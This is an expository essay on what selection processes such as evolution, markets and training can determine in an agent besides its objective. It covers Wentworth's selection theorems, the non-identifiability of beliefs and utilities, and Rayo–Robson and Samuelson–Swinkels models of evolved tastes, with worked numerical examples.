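# What a selection process can control in an agent besides its objective

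## Selectors, agents and the parts of a decision procedure

Selection produced many of the decision makers that economists, biologists and computer scientists study. Natural selection retains the animals that leave more offspring, markets retain the traders who keep their capital, and training procedures in machine learning retain the versions of a program that earned more reward. A *selector* is an outside process that compares candidates by a score and keeps or multiplies those that do well. Its *objective* is the quantity it uses to score them, which biologists call fitness.

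To act, an agent needs a goal, a view of the world, a way of revising that view, and a way of choosing actions based on it. Selection works on the whole agent, so in principle it can shape any of these, although people often describe its result by the goal alone, as when they say that animals want to reproduce or that firms want profit. Several fields have separately studied how much of each part selection can determine, and what is lost when the selector can produce only some kinds of agent.

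A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A commuter tries out phone apps that use a camera image of the morning sky to advise her whether to take an umbrella. She keeps the app whose advice has served her best. She is the selector, the apps are the agents, and her comfort is the objective. Compared with leaving the umbrella at home, taking it gains her 10 points on a rainy day and loses her 2 on a dry one. It rains on one day in five.

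One such app starts by giving rain a probability of 0.2 and dry weather 0.8, before it observes the sky. These starting probabilities are its *prior*. It then applies an *updating rule*, which turns a signal into revised probabilities. The standard one, Bayes' rule, multiplies the prior probability of each state of the world by the chance of seeing that signal in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the sky is grey on 70% of rainy mornings and 40% of dry ones. A grey sky then raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to about 0.30, and a clear sky lowers it to about 0.11. The app's *utility function* is the set of numbers it assigns to outcomes, here the commuter's own 10 and 2. Its *choice rule* combines probabilities and utilities to select an action, usually the one with the highest expected utility. Under a grey sky, the expected gain from taking the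 umbrella is about 3.0 and the expected loss about 1.4, so the app advises taking it. Under a clear sky, the figures are about 1.1 and 1.8, so it advises leaving the umbrella behind.

The prior, updating rule, utility function and choice rule make up the *decision procedure*. The commuter sees only the *policy*, the complete map from observations to actions (umbrella when grey, no umbrella when clear).

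In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) gives the general form of this division for an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it cannot fully observe. The agent has a model of which states produce which observations and of how its actions change the state. It updates a belief about the current state by Bayes' rule and follows the policy that maximises the expected utility of the whole course of events. Levine also gives a second description, from theoretical neuroscience, in which the goal is itself a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. Any bounded utility function on observations can be written as the logarithm of such a distribution, up to a constant, so the line between belief and goal depends partly on the notation.

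### Wentworth's selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed studying agents in general by asking what selection would produce. He starts from the programming term "type signature", which specifies what kind of data a function takes in and what kind it returns, but not how the function works. In his usage, an agent's type signature covers somewhat more. *Representation* concerns the agent's high-level components and the data structures that can represent them. *Interfaces* are the inputs and outputs that pass between those components, and between the agent and its environment. *Embedding* is the relation between this abstract description and the physical or computational material the agent is made of.

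For the umbrella app, the representation is a probability and two utilities, and the interfaces run from camera to updating rule to choice rule to screen. The embedding is less obvious, because the programmer may have stored the prior, 0.2, in the code or written only a two-line table that pairs grey with "take" and clear with "leave". Both versions give the same advice, but the second contains no explicit prior.

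A *selection theorem* is a result about which type signatures selection will favour in some broad class of environments. A theorem about the properties of all or most optimal strategies also counts, even if it doesn't mention selection, provided that some real process tends to find such strategies. Wentworth's examples include older results such as the regulator theorems (on when a good controller must contain a model of what it controls) and the Kelly criterion (on the size of bets that makes wealth grow fastest).

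His main illustration is the coherence theorems, which derive expected utility maximisation from consistency requirements. The classic one is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which Levine states for lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose that an agent can compare any two lotteries and never prefers in a circle. Suppose also that its preferences do not jump when probabilities change slightly, and that mixing the same third lottery into two others in equal proportion never reverses its ranking of them. Then some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent that breaks these conditions by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up where it started, but poorer. Competition may therefore eliminate such agents and leave ones that look like maximisers, although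 nobody designed them to be.

In Wentworth's terms, the coherence theorems yield a representation (a utility function and a probability distribution) and interfaces (observations update the distribution, and actions come out). They offer little on embedding. They assume that the agent interacts with its environment only through well-defined bets, and they establish only that it behaves like a maximiser of expected utility, which would also be true of the app with the two-line table.

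Readers of the post raised two main reservations. A long and mostly enthusiastic review by the user DragonGod compared selection theorems with a bound from computer science, which says that any algorithm that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs at least roughly *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case, whatever machine it runs on. A theorem about selected agents might likewise hold across every architecture and training method. But such a theorem applies only where its premises hold, and DragonGod objected that the coherence theorems assume too much. They require preferences that do not change with time, do not depend on how the agent reached its situation, and rank every pair of options. Humans meet none of these conditions very well, and neither do financial markets, even though markets are hard to exploit.

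Wentworth had already granted most of this. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that coherence arguments prove little without some further assumption, such as the existence of a resource like money that the agent does not value for its own sake. Wentworth replied that the existing theorems have "major problems in their implicit assumptions", and that these problems are the main reason the theorems fail for humans. He wanted theorems with better premises, but did not reject the form of the argument. In his example, an agent has an internal state on which nobody can bet. The result then gives several utility functions instead of one, as in a market, and undominated behaviour means only that no change could serve one of them better without serving another worse.

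DragonGod also had a more basic doubt, about whether "agent" is the right category. Language models that have learned only to predict text are powerful products of optimisation, but they do not look much like agents with goals. DragonGod would rather speak of "artifacts" and ask what any optimisation process with a given objective produces. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought the modeller was free to choose the description, and might describe the same human with propositional beliefs for one purpose and with probabilities for another. Wentworth replied that "we don't get to arbitrarily choose the type signature", because the system may not fit the description. For example, if a model's predictions have two separate peaks, an interface that reports a single best estimate with an error margin will mislead its users.

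That answer is sound, but it addresses Steiner's point better than DragonGod's. A description can fail to fit, but several may also fit equally well, as the two apps show. Wentworth's open questions include whether an agent has well-defined goals or a world model at all, and whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure, so the programme does not strictly presuppose what DragonGod doubts. Progress has been slow, though, and Thomas Kwa, who valued the post, said about two years later that he had not seen much research on selection theorems since.

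### Set, forced and left open

Claims that selection "produces" a feature of an agent conflate several things that need separate names. A feature is *set* if the selector can choose it. It is *forced* if every high-scoring agent must have it, and *left open* if agents with equal scores can differ in it. Whether a feature is set depends on what the selector can do, while whether it is forced or left open depends on the score, so a feature can be both set and left open. For example, a programmer who writes her own umbrella app can choose any prior, even though many different priors earn the same score, as shown below. A feature can also be forced when the selector cannot choose it, in which case selection will not produce a high-scoring agent.

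Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, gives an example of a forced feature. He considers individuals who choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they do not know, and looks for rules of behaviour that are best for evolution whatever the payoff distributions are. A simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities can achieve this, if it contains a utility function derived from the rate at which each outcome produces expected offspring. Any rule that achieves it must also have this utility function implicit in its choices. Optimality therefore requires the utility function but not explicit probabilities. The result concerns only what an observer could infer from the choices, and does not address how the utility function is embedded in the individual.

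### The selector without limits

Suppose first that the selector can produce any policy. The commuter's problem has two observations and two actions, so there are four policies. Never taking the umbrella scores an average of 0 per day. Always taking it scores 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. Taking it only under a clear sky scores −0.36, and taking it only under a grey sky scores 0.76, so the selector picks the grey-sky policy. Its score is the *first best*, the highest expected score that any policy could reach with all the information that the selector and agent hold between them.

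The utility function is redundant in this solution. One can always be written down, as Rayo and Robson (2012) do in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* by giving the agent a utility of 1 if it takes the best action for its situation and 0 otherwise. But this function only lists the correct actions, and the agent is what they call an "automaton", hard-wired to respond correctly to each signal. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, make the same point with foraging. An animal divides its time among several foods and can look for each food in several places, with a certain chance of success for each combination. If these chances have stayed the same for long enough, natural selection can fix the best place to look for each food and then the division of time that yields the most offspring, which leaves the animal no judgement to exercise.

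The selector can also reach the first best by giving the agent an accurate prior, Bayes' rule and a utility function equal to the objective, and letting it work out the rest. Rayo and Robson treat this as a trivial case too, since an agent that knows everything relevant and cares only about fitness will do what is best for fitness. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) restrict how the agent can process information. They say in a footnote that without this restriction the solution is trivial: attach a larger utility to success than to failure, and have the agent use Bayes' rule.

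Neither route is plausible for complex creatures or machines. The automaton needs an entry for every situation. If the umbrella app consulted ten yes-or-no signs instead of one, its table would need 1,024 lines. A Bayesian app would need only about twenty-two numbers if the signs were independent given the weather: one for the prior, twenty for how often each sign appears in rain and in dry weather, and one for the ratio of the stakes. Rayo and Robson suggest that an animal that draws inferences is more efficient than one with an immense list of contingent actions, though they call this speculative. Robson and Robalino add that local conditions are often too new for selection to have prepared a response. The fully informed agent is implausible because it needs knowledge that creatures aren't born with. No human, for example, is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects the health of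 their children.

The interesting cases are those in which the selector cannot produce every possible decision procedure. The procedures it can produce are the *admissible designs*, and the best score among them is the *second best*. If no app on offer had access to the camera, the commuter could do no better than one that always outputs "take it", and her second best would be 0.4. That is 0.36 below the best score possible for an app that can see the sky, and this shortfall is the app's *regret*.

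### Why behaviour does not separate beliefs from utilities

A selector that scores behaviour can reward a belief or a utility only through what the agent does. It turns out that a change in one can exactly cancel a change in the other. Write *p(s)* for the prior probability of state *s*, *ℓ(x|s)* for the chance of signal *x* in that state, and *u(a,s)* for the utility of action *a* there. After the signal, an agent that follows Bayes' rule ranks its actions by the sum

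Σₛ *p(s)* *ℓ(x|s)* *u(a,s)*.

(Bayes' rule also divides by the overall probability of the signal, but that number is the same for every action and cannot affect the ranking.) Now take any positive weight *w(s)* for each state. Multiply the prior by it and renormalise, and divide the utilities by it:

*p′(s)* = *p(s)* *w(s)* / *W*, where *W* = Σₛ *p(s)* *w(s)*, and *u′(a,s)* = *u(a,s)* / *w(s)*.

The weights cancel in each term of the sum, leaving the old term divided by *W*. Every action's total is therefore divided by the same positive number, so the ranking of the actions does not change. This holds after every possible signal, because *x* was arbitrary.

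The commuter's app gives rain a probability of 0.2 and uses stakes of 10 for rain and 2 for dry weather. Applying weights of 2.5 to rain and 0.625 to dry weather produces a different app, which gives each a probability of 0.5 and uses stakes of 4 for rain and 3.2 for dry weather. The two apps compare as follows.

| Morning sky | First app: chance of rain | Expected gain and cost of umbrella | Second app: chance of rain | Expected gain and cost of umbrella | Advice of both |
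|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 0.20 | 2.0 and 1.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 and 1.6 | Take it |
| Grey | 0.30 | 3.0 and 1.4 | 0.64 | 2.5 and 1.2 | Take it |
| Clear | 0.11 | 1.1 and 1.8 | 0.33 | 1.3 and 2.1 | Leave it |

On a grey morning one app assigns rain a low probability and the other a high one, but no record of their advice, however long, can distinguish them, so the advice does not determine the prior. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the same formula for two states and notes that under it any belief strictly between 0 and 1 can account for the same choices. For agents that act over many steps, Levine reports the corresponding result that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both model and goal from behaviour, even in principle.

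Economists restore a unique prior by requiring that utility not depend on the state. Suppose the apps also placed bets for money, and a given sum had the same utility in rain as in sunshine. Dividing that utility by *w(s)* would make it depend on the weather unless *w* were the same in both states, in which case renormalising returns the original prior. Only one prior therefore meets the requirement. The requirement cannot be applied to the umbrella decision alone, because staying dry in a downpour and carrying an umbrella in sunshine are different outcomes, and an app need not value them on a common scale.

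The requirement that utility be state-independent is an assumption, though, and often a doubtful one. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an old example about a woman whose husband is paralysed by illness. She gives him a 10% chance of recovery, and money is worth more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth three times as much (a figure chosen for illustration), she will bet as though the chance were 25%, and an observer who assumes state-independent utility will record the wrong belief. The original example comes from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability rests on this assumption. Savage conceded that the problem was serious and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". An observer can tell from an agent's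 choices whether some state-independent utility function would fit them, but not whether the agent actually has that function.

Other remedies use other data. Some let the agent influence which state occurs, or compare prizes across states. Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the agent has no stake. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he received, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs. If they show that she would put the chance of a placebo at 25% given recovery and at 56.25% given none, then her overall probability of recovery in the trial must be 20%, because only that figure makes the weighted average of the two equal 50%. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 10%, which is the belief she held before she heard about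 the trial.

Some theorists have replied that this does not matter, because every pair of belief and utility that fits the choices also predicts the same further choices. They are right if a selector's agents will only ever face the task on which it scored them. Tsakas answers that people want beliefs for other uses, as when an investor asks a property expert where prices are going. The commuter is in the same position if she starts to plan picnics using the second app's rain forecasts. The app's umbrella advice is flawless, but its forecasts greatly overstate the chance of rain, and she could not have learned this from the way she selected it.

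The same equivalence lets a selector correct for a mistaken prior by changing the agent's utilities. Suppose that every available app has a fixed assumption of a 50% chance of rain. With the commuter's true stakes of 10 and 2, such an app recommends the umbrella every day and scores 0.4. With stakes of 4 and 3.2, it scores 0.76, because the misstated stakes fully offset the mistaken prior. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that natural selection is often in this situation, since small mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more or a little less, whereas building a brain with innate knowledge of vitamin A would be vastly harder. But utilities are attached to states, not signals. They can offset a mistaken prior because that mistake is the same whatever the agent observes. An app that gets no information about the sky gives the same advice every morning whatever its stakes, so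 no choice of utilities can raise its score above 0.4.

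## Evolution as the designer of utility for an agent with its own information

Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, yet people want food, warmth and status for their own sake, and many have fewer children than they could afford. To explain this, economists have borrowed the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, such as a firm's owner) depends on the actions of another (the agent, such as the firm's manager), who knows things the principal does not. The game theorist Ken Binmore suggested treating natural selection as the principal and the individual animal as the agent. In this metaphor, the "aim" of selection is shorthand for the fact that types with more offspring come to dominate the population. The comparison is limited because an owner can only pay a manager to behave differently, whereas selection can change what an animal likes.

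### Why selection leaves choices to the individual

An animal that stored the right response to every situation would need no preferences. A footnote in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares storing responses with storing utilities. Suppose there are *N* possible meals, each with a different fitness value, and the animal meets them two at a time. Storing the better meal of every pair takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries, or 4,950 for a hundred meals. Storing one utility per meal takes a hundred entries, plus a fixed amount of machinery for comparing two numbers. Storing utilities therefore takes fewer resources once *N* is large enough, however much each entry requires.

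Novelty is a second reason. In Robson and Robalino's foraging problem, the chances of finding food change too fast for selection to fix the routine, but the individual can see where the food is this season. Selection then only has to give her a utility function equal to the rate at which each diet produces offspring. She finds the best place for each food, divides her time accordingly, and does as well as if selection had fitted her routine to the local chances.

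Sometimes the individual has to discover those chances too. Robson models this as a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines whose payouts are unknown. Each pull yields some rate of consumption, and consumption yields offspring. Under the rule of thumb that Robson proved sufficient, the individual tries the two arms in turn and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them. Once the total passes a preset threshold, the individual stays with the leading arm permanently.

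Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, doubts that this explains the origin of utility. The rule is simple to compute, but it requires a faultless running memory, perhaps over a long period. Under his less demanding alternative, the animal repeats its last choice if the result was satisfying and switches if it was not. It may keep switching forever, even with the correct utility function. Vromen concludes that Robson has shown why intelligence is advantageous but has assumed that utilities exist. He adds that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with automatons, or that bandit problems mattered to them.

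A 1978 experiment cited by Robson weakens the objection about memory. Great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. They gave up some reward early on in order to learn, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. Nobody knows what rule they used, but a small bird can evidently learn well enough for the utility function to be worth having. Vromen's historical objection still stands, because identifying the best design in a model is not evidence that evolution actually chose between the designs.

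### Why the utility function is not offspring alone

None of this explains why the individual should care about food when she could watch how many offspring each diet produces and choose accordingly. Robson answers that she would have too little data, because in a stable population an asexual animal has only one offspring on average, and a couple has two.

Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual who does not know this tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. She sees A do better with probability 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so she commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. A second trial of each option would raise the probability of choosing A only to 20/27, or about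 74%. A rival with an inborn preference for A always chooses it and averages 5/3 offspring, while the experimenter averages 14/9 from the option she commits to. If this gap recurred in every generation, the rival's type would double relative to the experimenter's in about ten generations. An inborn preference in effect lets an individual rely on the experience of a great many ancestors instead of her own.

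Robson compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which could search only a limited number of moves ahead. It therefore had to score the positions it reached by which pieces were left and where they stood. Such scores could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games. Rooks have no value in themselves under the rules of chess, but a program that cannot search to the end of the game plays better if it assigns them value.

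### Two signals about one state

In the foraging example, the two kinds of knowledge are about different things. Inherited utilities reflect how food affects the number of offspring, and the individual sees for herself how much food her effort yields. Often, though, ancestral and personal experience both bear on the same question, such as how much risk to take in crossing a river. Rayo and Robson built their 2012 model for this case.

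An individual takes an action *x* once. Her fitness is *y* = φ(*x*, σ), where σ is a state of the world that she cannot observe before she acts. Two signals, *s* and *t*, are correlated with σ. The signal *s* represents features of the environment that stayed constant long enough for selection to respond to them, such as the energy value of fatty food. The signal *t* represents local information that only a living individual can gather, such as the position and strength of her prey. The distribution of the state is *f*(σ|*s*,*t*) given both signals and *g*(σ|*t*) given *t* alone. The best action given both signals is *x*\*(*s*,*t*), which maximises expected fitness under *f*. A design that produces this action for every *s* and *t* reaches the first best.

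Selection first fixes a utility function, which can reflect *s*. The individual then observes *t* and maximises expected utility. Rayo and Robson assume that trial and error has already found the best utility function of the permitted kind, and do not model the mutations and deaths that led to it. They distinguish four cases by what the individual knows and what her utility may depend on.

| | Utility may depend on *t* | Utility may not depend on *t* |
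|---|---|---|
| **She knows *s*** | I: either of the designs in II and III | II: utility equals fitness, *y* |
| **She does not know *s*** | III: utility is 1 for *x*\*(*s*,*t*) and 0 for any other action | IV: utility is *y* plus a taste for certain actions, α(*x*,*s*) |

Case II assumes a fully informed agent and case III an automaton, and neither describes humans realistically. Partners with compatible immune systems appear to smell better, which suggests that people have a taste for compatibility where they lack knowledge of it. Human utility responds somewhat to local conditions (a cold drink is pleasant when the body is too warm), but not as completely as an automaton's would have to. Rayo and Robson therefore concentrate on case IV, in which the individual knows only *t* and inherited tastes must substitute for *s*.

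### The theorem and its proof

By the main theorem, case IV also reaches the first best under certain conditions. Higher values of either signal must shift the whole distribution of the state upwards, and a higher state must raise the return on additional action. That return must also diminish as the action increases. If there are several actions, more of one must never lower the return on another. The best action then rises with both *s* and *t*.

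For a single action, the utility function is

*U*(*x*, *y*, *s*) = *y* + α(*x*, *s*), where α(*x*, *s*) = −∫₀ˣ E[φₓ(*z*, σ) | *t*(*z*, *s*)] d*z*.

Here φₓ is the gain in fitness from a little more of the action, and *t*(*z*, *s*) is the local signal that would make *z* the best action given *s*. The expectation uses *g*, the individual's own belief. The formula comes from considering an individual who has observed the signal that makes some action *z* correct. If she cared only about offspring, she would usually want a little more or a little less than *z*, because she does not know *s*. The slope of the taste α exactly cancels this inclination. With several actions, the formula adds up one such term for each.

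The proof for one action is short. The slope of expected utility at *x*, for an individual who has observed *t*, is

E[φₓ(*x*, σ) | *t*] − E[φₓ(*x*, σ) | *t*(*x*, *s*)].

At *x* = *x*\*(*s*,*t*), the signal that makes *x* correct is the one she has observed, so the two terms are equal and the slope is zero. The best action rises with the local signal, so a smaller *x* would be correct only for a signal lower than *t*. A lower signal means lower states and so a lower return on the action, which makes the second term smaller than the first and the slope positive. (The 2012 draft has this inequality reversed.) Similarly, the slope is negative for any larger *x*. Expected utility therefore rises up to *x*\*(*s*,*t*) and falls after it, and the individual chooses the best action without knowing *s*.

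An individual whose utility equals offspring alone acts only on *t*, but the best action changes with *s*. Her choices can therefore be right for at most one value of *s*.

### A worked case

Suppose that fitness falls with the square of the distance between action and state, so *y* = −(*x* − σ)². Before the signals arrive nothing is known about σ. Each signal equals σ plus an independent, normally distributed error, with variance *v*ₛ for *s* and *v*ₜ for *t*. The best estimate of the state from both signals, and so the best action, is λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ is the share of the total precision that belongs to *s* (precision is one divided by the variance). The theorem's formula then gives

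*U* = *y* − λ/(1 − λ) · (*x* − *s*)².

With equal precisions, λ is one half, and the two terms have equal weight. Let *s* = 0 and *t* = 2. The individual's own estimate of the state is 2, so apart from a constant she maximises −(*x* − 2)² − *x*², and she chooses *x* = 1. Someone who had observed both signals would also choose 1, their average. If she cared only about offspring, she would choose 2. Let *v* be the common variance. Averaged over all signals, expected fitness is −*v* if she cares only about offspring and −*v*/2 under the theorem's design.

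By her own estimate, she gives up a unit of expected fitness to satisfy a taste. An observer with only her information would conclude that she values something other than offspring, and would be right about her utility function. But the taste exists because the choice it leads to is better for her offspring, given all the evidence.

The weight on the taste, λ/(1 − λ), equals *v*ₜ/*v*ₛ. The taste should therefore double in strength if the individual's information becomes half as precise, and vanish if her information is perfect. In a later version of the paper (2014), Rayo and Robson argue more generally that the strength of an evolved preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of its object's significance. People often assume instead that it is proportional to what the object contributes to fitness.

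Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall because a hiker has to cross so many, yet hikers worry more about polar bears. A hiker has few good reasons to approach a large animal with fangs, and ancestral experience is enough to determine the right response. But there are many good reasons to cross a river, and whether to do so depends on conditions that only the hiker can assess, so a strong inborn fear would interfere with the decision.

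The model can also be applied to work. If fitness is earnings minus the cost of effort, the optimal utility function multiplies that cost by 1/(1 − λ) and adds a liking for effort that depends on *s*. The same exertion can therefore feel harder in one task than in another, even though its fitness cost is the same. They find it plausible that walking ten kilometres seems less effort with a magnificent view than on the way to work. Both examples illustrate the model without testing it.

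### Copying others

The model's account of imitation is closer to experimental evidence. Suppose two individuals face the same local conditions and act one after the other. The second observes the first one's action, but not the signal behind it. If all signals are equally precise, the first chooses (*s* + *t*₁)/2, and the best choice for the second is the average of all three signals, (*s* + *t*₁ + *t*₂)/3. This equals two thirds of the first one's action plus one third of the second's own signal. Selection can produce this choice by giving the second individual a utility function that subtracts twice the squared distance between the two actions, so that it dislikes acting differently from the first. The function need not contain *s* separately, because the first individual's action already reflects it.

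If *s* is four times as precise as a personal signal, the weight on the other's action rises from 2/3 to 5/6. Animals should therefore copy each other most readily where ancestral information is good. Rayo and Robson cite experiments on monkeys by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka. The monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly acquire one when they see another monkey react with fear. They learn to fear flowers this way much less readily.

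The finding fits the model, but a monkey born with a fairly strong suspicion of snakes and no taste for conformity would also need little evidence to become afraid. Similarly, in the worked case, an individual who cares only about offspring will also choose 1 when *t* is 2 if her prior belief about σ is centred on 0 with variance *v*. Rayo and Robson set inborn knowledge aside as unrealistic, which is convincing for immune systems. Vromen, however, criticises Robson for treating utilities as wholly inherited and learning as unaffected by inheritance, and the monkey finding lends his criticism some support. Samuelson and Swinkels would reply that tastes evolve more easily than knowledge, but that is a difference of degree.

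### When tastes cannot replace knowledge

A simple example shows that the theorem depends on its assumptions about direction. Half the berries in each habitat are red and half are green. In half of the habitats the red berries are edible and the green ones poisonous, and in the other half the reverse is true. An animal gains one unit of fitness by eating an edible berry or leaving a poisonous one, and otherwise gains nothing. Selection has had time to respond to the kind of habitat, *s*, and the animal sees the berry's colour, *t*. Written as bits, the state is *s* XOR *t*, which is 1 when exactly one of the two signals is 1.

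The animal does not know which kind of habitat it lives in, so it gives any berry an even chance of being edible, whatever its colour. Suppose its utility can depend on what it does, on whether the berry is edible and on *s*, but not directly on colour. Then eating has the same expected utility for red and green berries, and so does leaving them. The animal therefore treats both colours alike and is right half the time. No choice of utilities improves on this, even though *s* and *t* together determine whether the berry is edible. Telling the animal *s* would raise its score from one half to one.

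The theorem's assumptions rule out the berry example, because a change from green to red makes the berry more likely to be edible in one kind of habitat and less likely in the other. Rayo and Robson also give a condition for problems with finitely many states and signals. The individual's beliefs form a matrix with one column for each signal, listing the probability she gives to each state after seeing it. If no column is a weighted sum of the others (that is, if the rank equals the number of signals), some utility function reproduces the expected fitness of every action after every signal. In the berry example, both columns are (1/2, 1/2), so the matrix has rank one and fails the condition, which requires rank two.

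They point out that this condition holds "generically", meaning that a table chosen at random would almost certainly satisfy it. Formally, the berry example is then no longer an exception, because the slightest asymmetry restores the rank. But the resulting design is peculiar. Suppose red berries are the edible ones in 51% of habitats, and the animal's beliefs reflect this. It now gives a red berry a 51% chance of being edible and a green one 49%. Where red berries are edible, a utility of 1 for the correct response makes the animal behave perfectly. Where green ones are edible, selection must reward the *wrong* response. The animal then eats green berries because it prefers poisonous berries and believes green ones are slightly more likely to be poisonous.

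This design scores one in both habitats, but if the animal's estimate fell from 51% to 49%, it would be wrong about every berry. Utilities that reproduce fitness exactly are no more plausible. In the habitat with edible red berries, representing a fitness of 1 or 0 would require eating to be worth 25.5 when the berry is edible and −24.5 when it is not. The rank condition guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but not that it would still work if the animal's beliefs were slightly wrong.

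A taste for red berries, or for green ones, solves the problem. It makes utility depend on *t*, so it belongs to case III, but it requires only one link between a colour and a pleasure, far less than the automaton's complete list. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that real utility depends on local information to a limited extent, but exclude this from case IV for simplicity. This limited dependence is necessary when the meaning of a cue varies between habitats.

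### Reading one's own tastes

A different difficulty arises if the individual is too good at inference. In the model, she "learns" her utility function before she acts, and that function contains *s*, but she uses only *t* to form her belief about the state. An ideal Bayesian would also treat her own tastes as evidence. If she finds that she is averse to moving away from zero, and understands how such aversions evolve, she can conclude that *s* = 0.

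In the worked case this leads her to the wrong choice. After inferring *s*, she correctly revises her estimate of the state from 2 to 1. But she still has the taste, so she maximises −(*x* − 1)² − *x*² and chooses 0.5. The ancestral evidence has influenced her twice, through her belief and through her utility. The hiker would make the same mistake if she raised her estimate of the danger from bears because she took her dread of them as evidence, and then let the dread affect her decision as well.

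The table compares four designs for *s* = 0, *t* = 2 and equal precisions. The last column gives the average shortfall in fitness over all values of the signals.

| Individual | Estimate of the state | Utility | Action | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about offspring, does not know *s* | 2 | *y* | 2 | *v*/2 |
| Rayo and Robson's design | 2 | *y* − *x*² | 1 | 0 |
| Has inborn knowledge of *s* | 1 | *y* | 1 | 0 |
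| Infers *s* from her tastes | 1 | *y* − *x*² | 0.5 | *v*/8 |

The loss from double counting is only a quarter of the loss from having no taste at all, so evolved tastes are still useful despite the objection. But the objection shows that the theorem needs an individual who draws perfect statistical inferences about the outside world and infers nothing from her own tastes. That assumption is reasonable for a squirrel but less so for a human. If individuals could read their tastes reliably, selection would do better to weaken the tastes until they were barely detectable and rely on individuals to draw inferences from them. The tastes would then give individuals information about *s*, which the model assumes selection cannot do.

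### When the environment changes

In a stable environment the second and third designs in the table have the same score, so selection does not determine which one evolves. But they lead to different choices once conditions change. Suppose a perfect instrument shows the individual that the state is 2. With inborn knowledge, she drops her prior belief and chooses 2, but with an inborn taste she still chooses 1, because nothing she learns affects the term −*x*² in her utility. Modern eaters are in a similar position, since knowing that a food is unhealthy does not stop it from tasting good. Samuelson and Swinkels note that abundant food, information about diet and an "anachronistic" utility function together produce inner conflict.

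An outdated taste can still be useful if conditions have changed only slightly. Suppose the inherited *s* is now wrong by an amount *d* on average, while *t* remains accurate. With equal precisions, the individual's action is off by *d*/2 on average, and her expected fitness is −*v*/2 − *d*²/4, compared with −*v* without the taste. The taste therefore helps if *d* is below about 1.4 standard deviations of a signal's error and hurts if *d* is larger.

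Rayo and Robson suggest that humans have passed such a point, and mention contraception in particular. They also apply the later version of their model to the demographic transition, the historical fall in birth rates as incomes rose. A taste for consumption that once compensated for an individual's ignorance could now reduce the number of her children. The theorem does not establish this, however, because it leaves the form of the utility function partly open. Rayo and Robson note that, since fitness is itself a function of action and state, the same utility can be written without mentioning offspring. One individual might want children as such, and another might want the actions and circumstances that used to lead to them. Before contraception the two would have behaved identically. Once sex and children could be separated, only the first would still pursue children, and falling birth rates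 suggest that humans are a good deal like the second.

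## When one updating rule must serve every signal

In Rayo and Robson's model, inherited tastes can produce the best possible choice because the individual draws correct inferences from everything she observes. Real animals misread some kinds of evidence more than others. A hunter may judge well from tracks whether a valley holds game, but conclude too readily from a few good years that famine is unlikely. Samuelson and Swinkels asked which tastes selection would produce in an animal that cannot tell how much to trust each kind of evidence.

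In this model, an animal makes a single decision to accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat, and then either succeeds (survives long enough to reproduce) or fails. Accepting leads to success with probability *p* and rejecting with probability *q*, and both vary from one occasion to the next. The animal receives a noisy signal *s* about *p* and another, *r*, about *q*. A rule φ turns each signal into an estimated probability, with higher signals giving higher estimates. The animal must use the same φ for both signals, even if one is reliable and the other is not.

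Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. Accepting has its own utility *y*, regardless of the outcome. If *y* is zero, the animal eats only because it expects eating to help it reproduce, and if *y* is positive, it also likes eating. The animal estimates the advantage of accepting as δ = φ(*s*) − φ(*r*), while the true advantage is Δ = *p* − *q*. It accepts when *y* + δ > 0. Mutations vary *y*, and the value that gives the highest probability of success comes to dominate the population.

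### Why tastes might change more easily than knowledge

Samuelson and Swinkels justify the restriction by arguing that selection can adjust tastes more easily than knowledge. For knowledge to replace sexual desire, for example, people would have to be born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, that this chance depends on a partner's age and health, and that asymmetrical features can indicate genetic damage. A brain containing such facts would have to arise by trial and error from a vastly larger range of possible designs.

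The amount of information also matters. Humans seem to have some inborn knowledge of grammar, but a fairly complete description of basic grammar can fit in a couple of dozen pages. A summary of scientific knowledge about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and would probably still guide eating less well than taste does. Learning cannot supply the missing knowledge, because births are too rare to learn from and nobody lives long enough to discover that famine can follow generations of plenty. Extra intelligence also has drawbacks, because human brains use a great deal of energy, make childbirth dangerous and prolong childhood.

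An animal that could apply Bayes' rule to each signal separately would not need to enjoy the act of eating, and enjoying it could only make its choices worse. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore take the many things people enjoy for their own sake as a sign that people process information imperfectly.

### The error at the point of indifference

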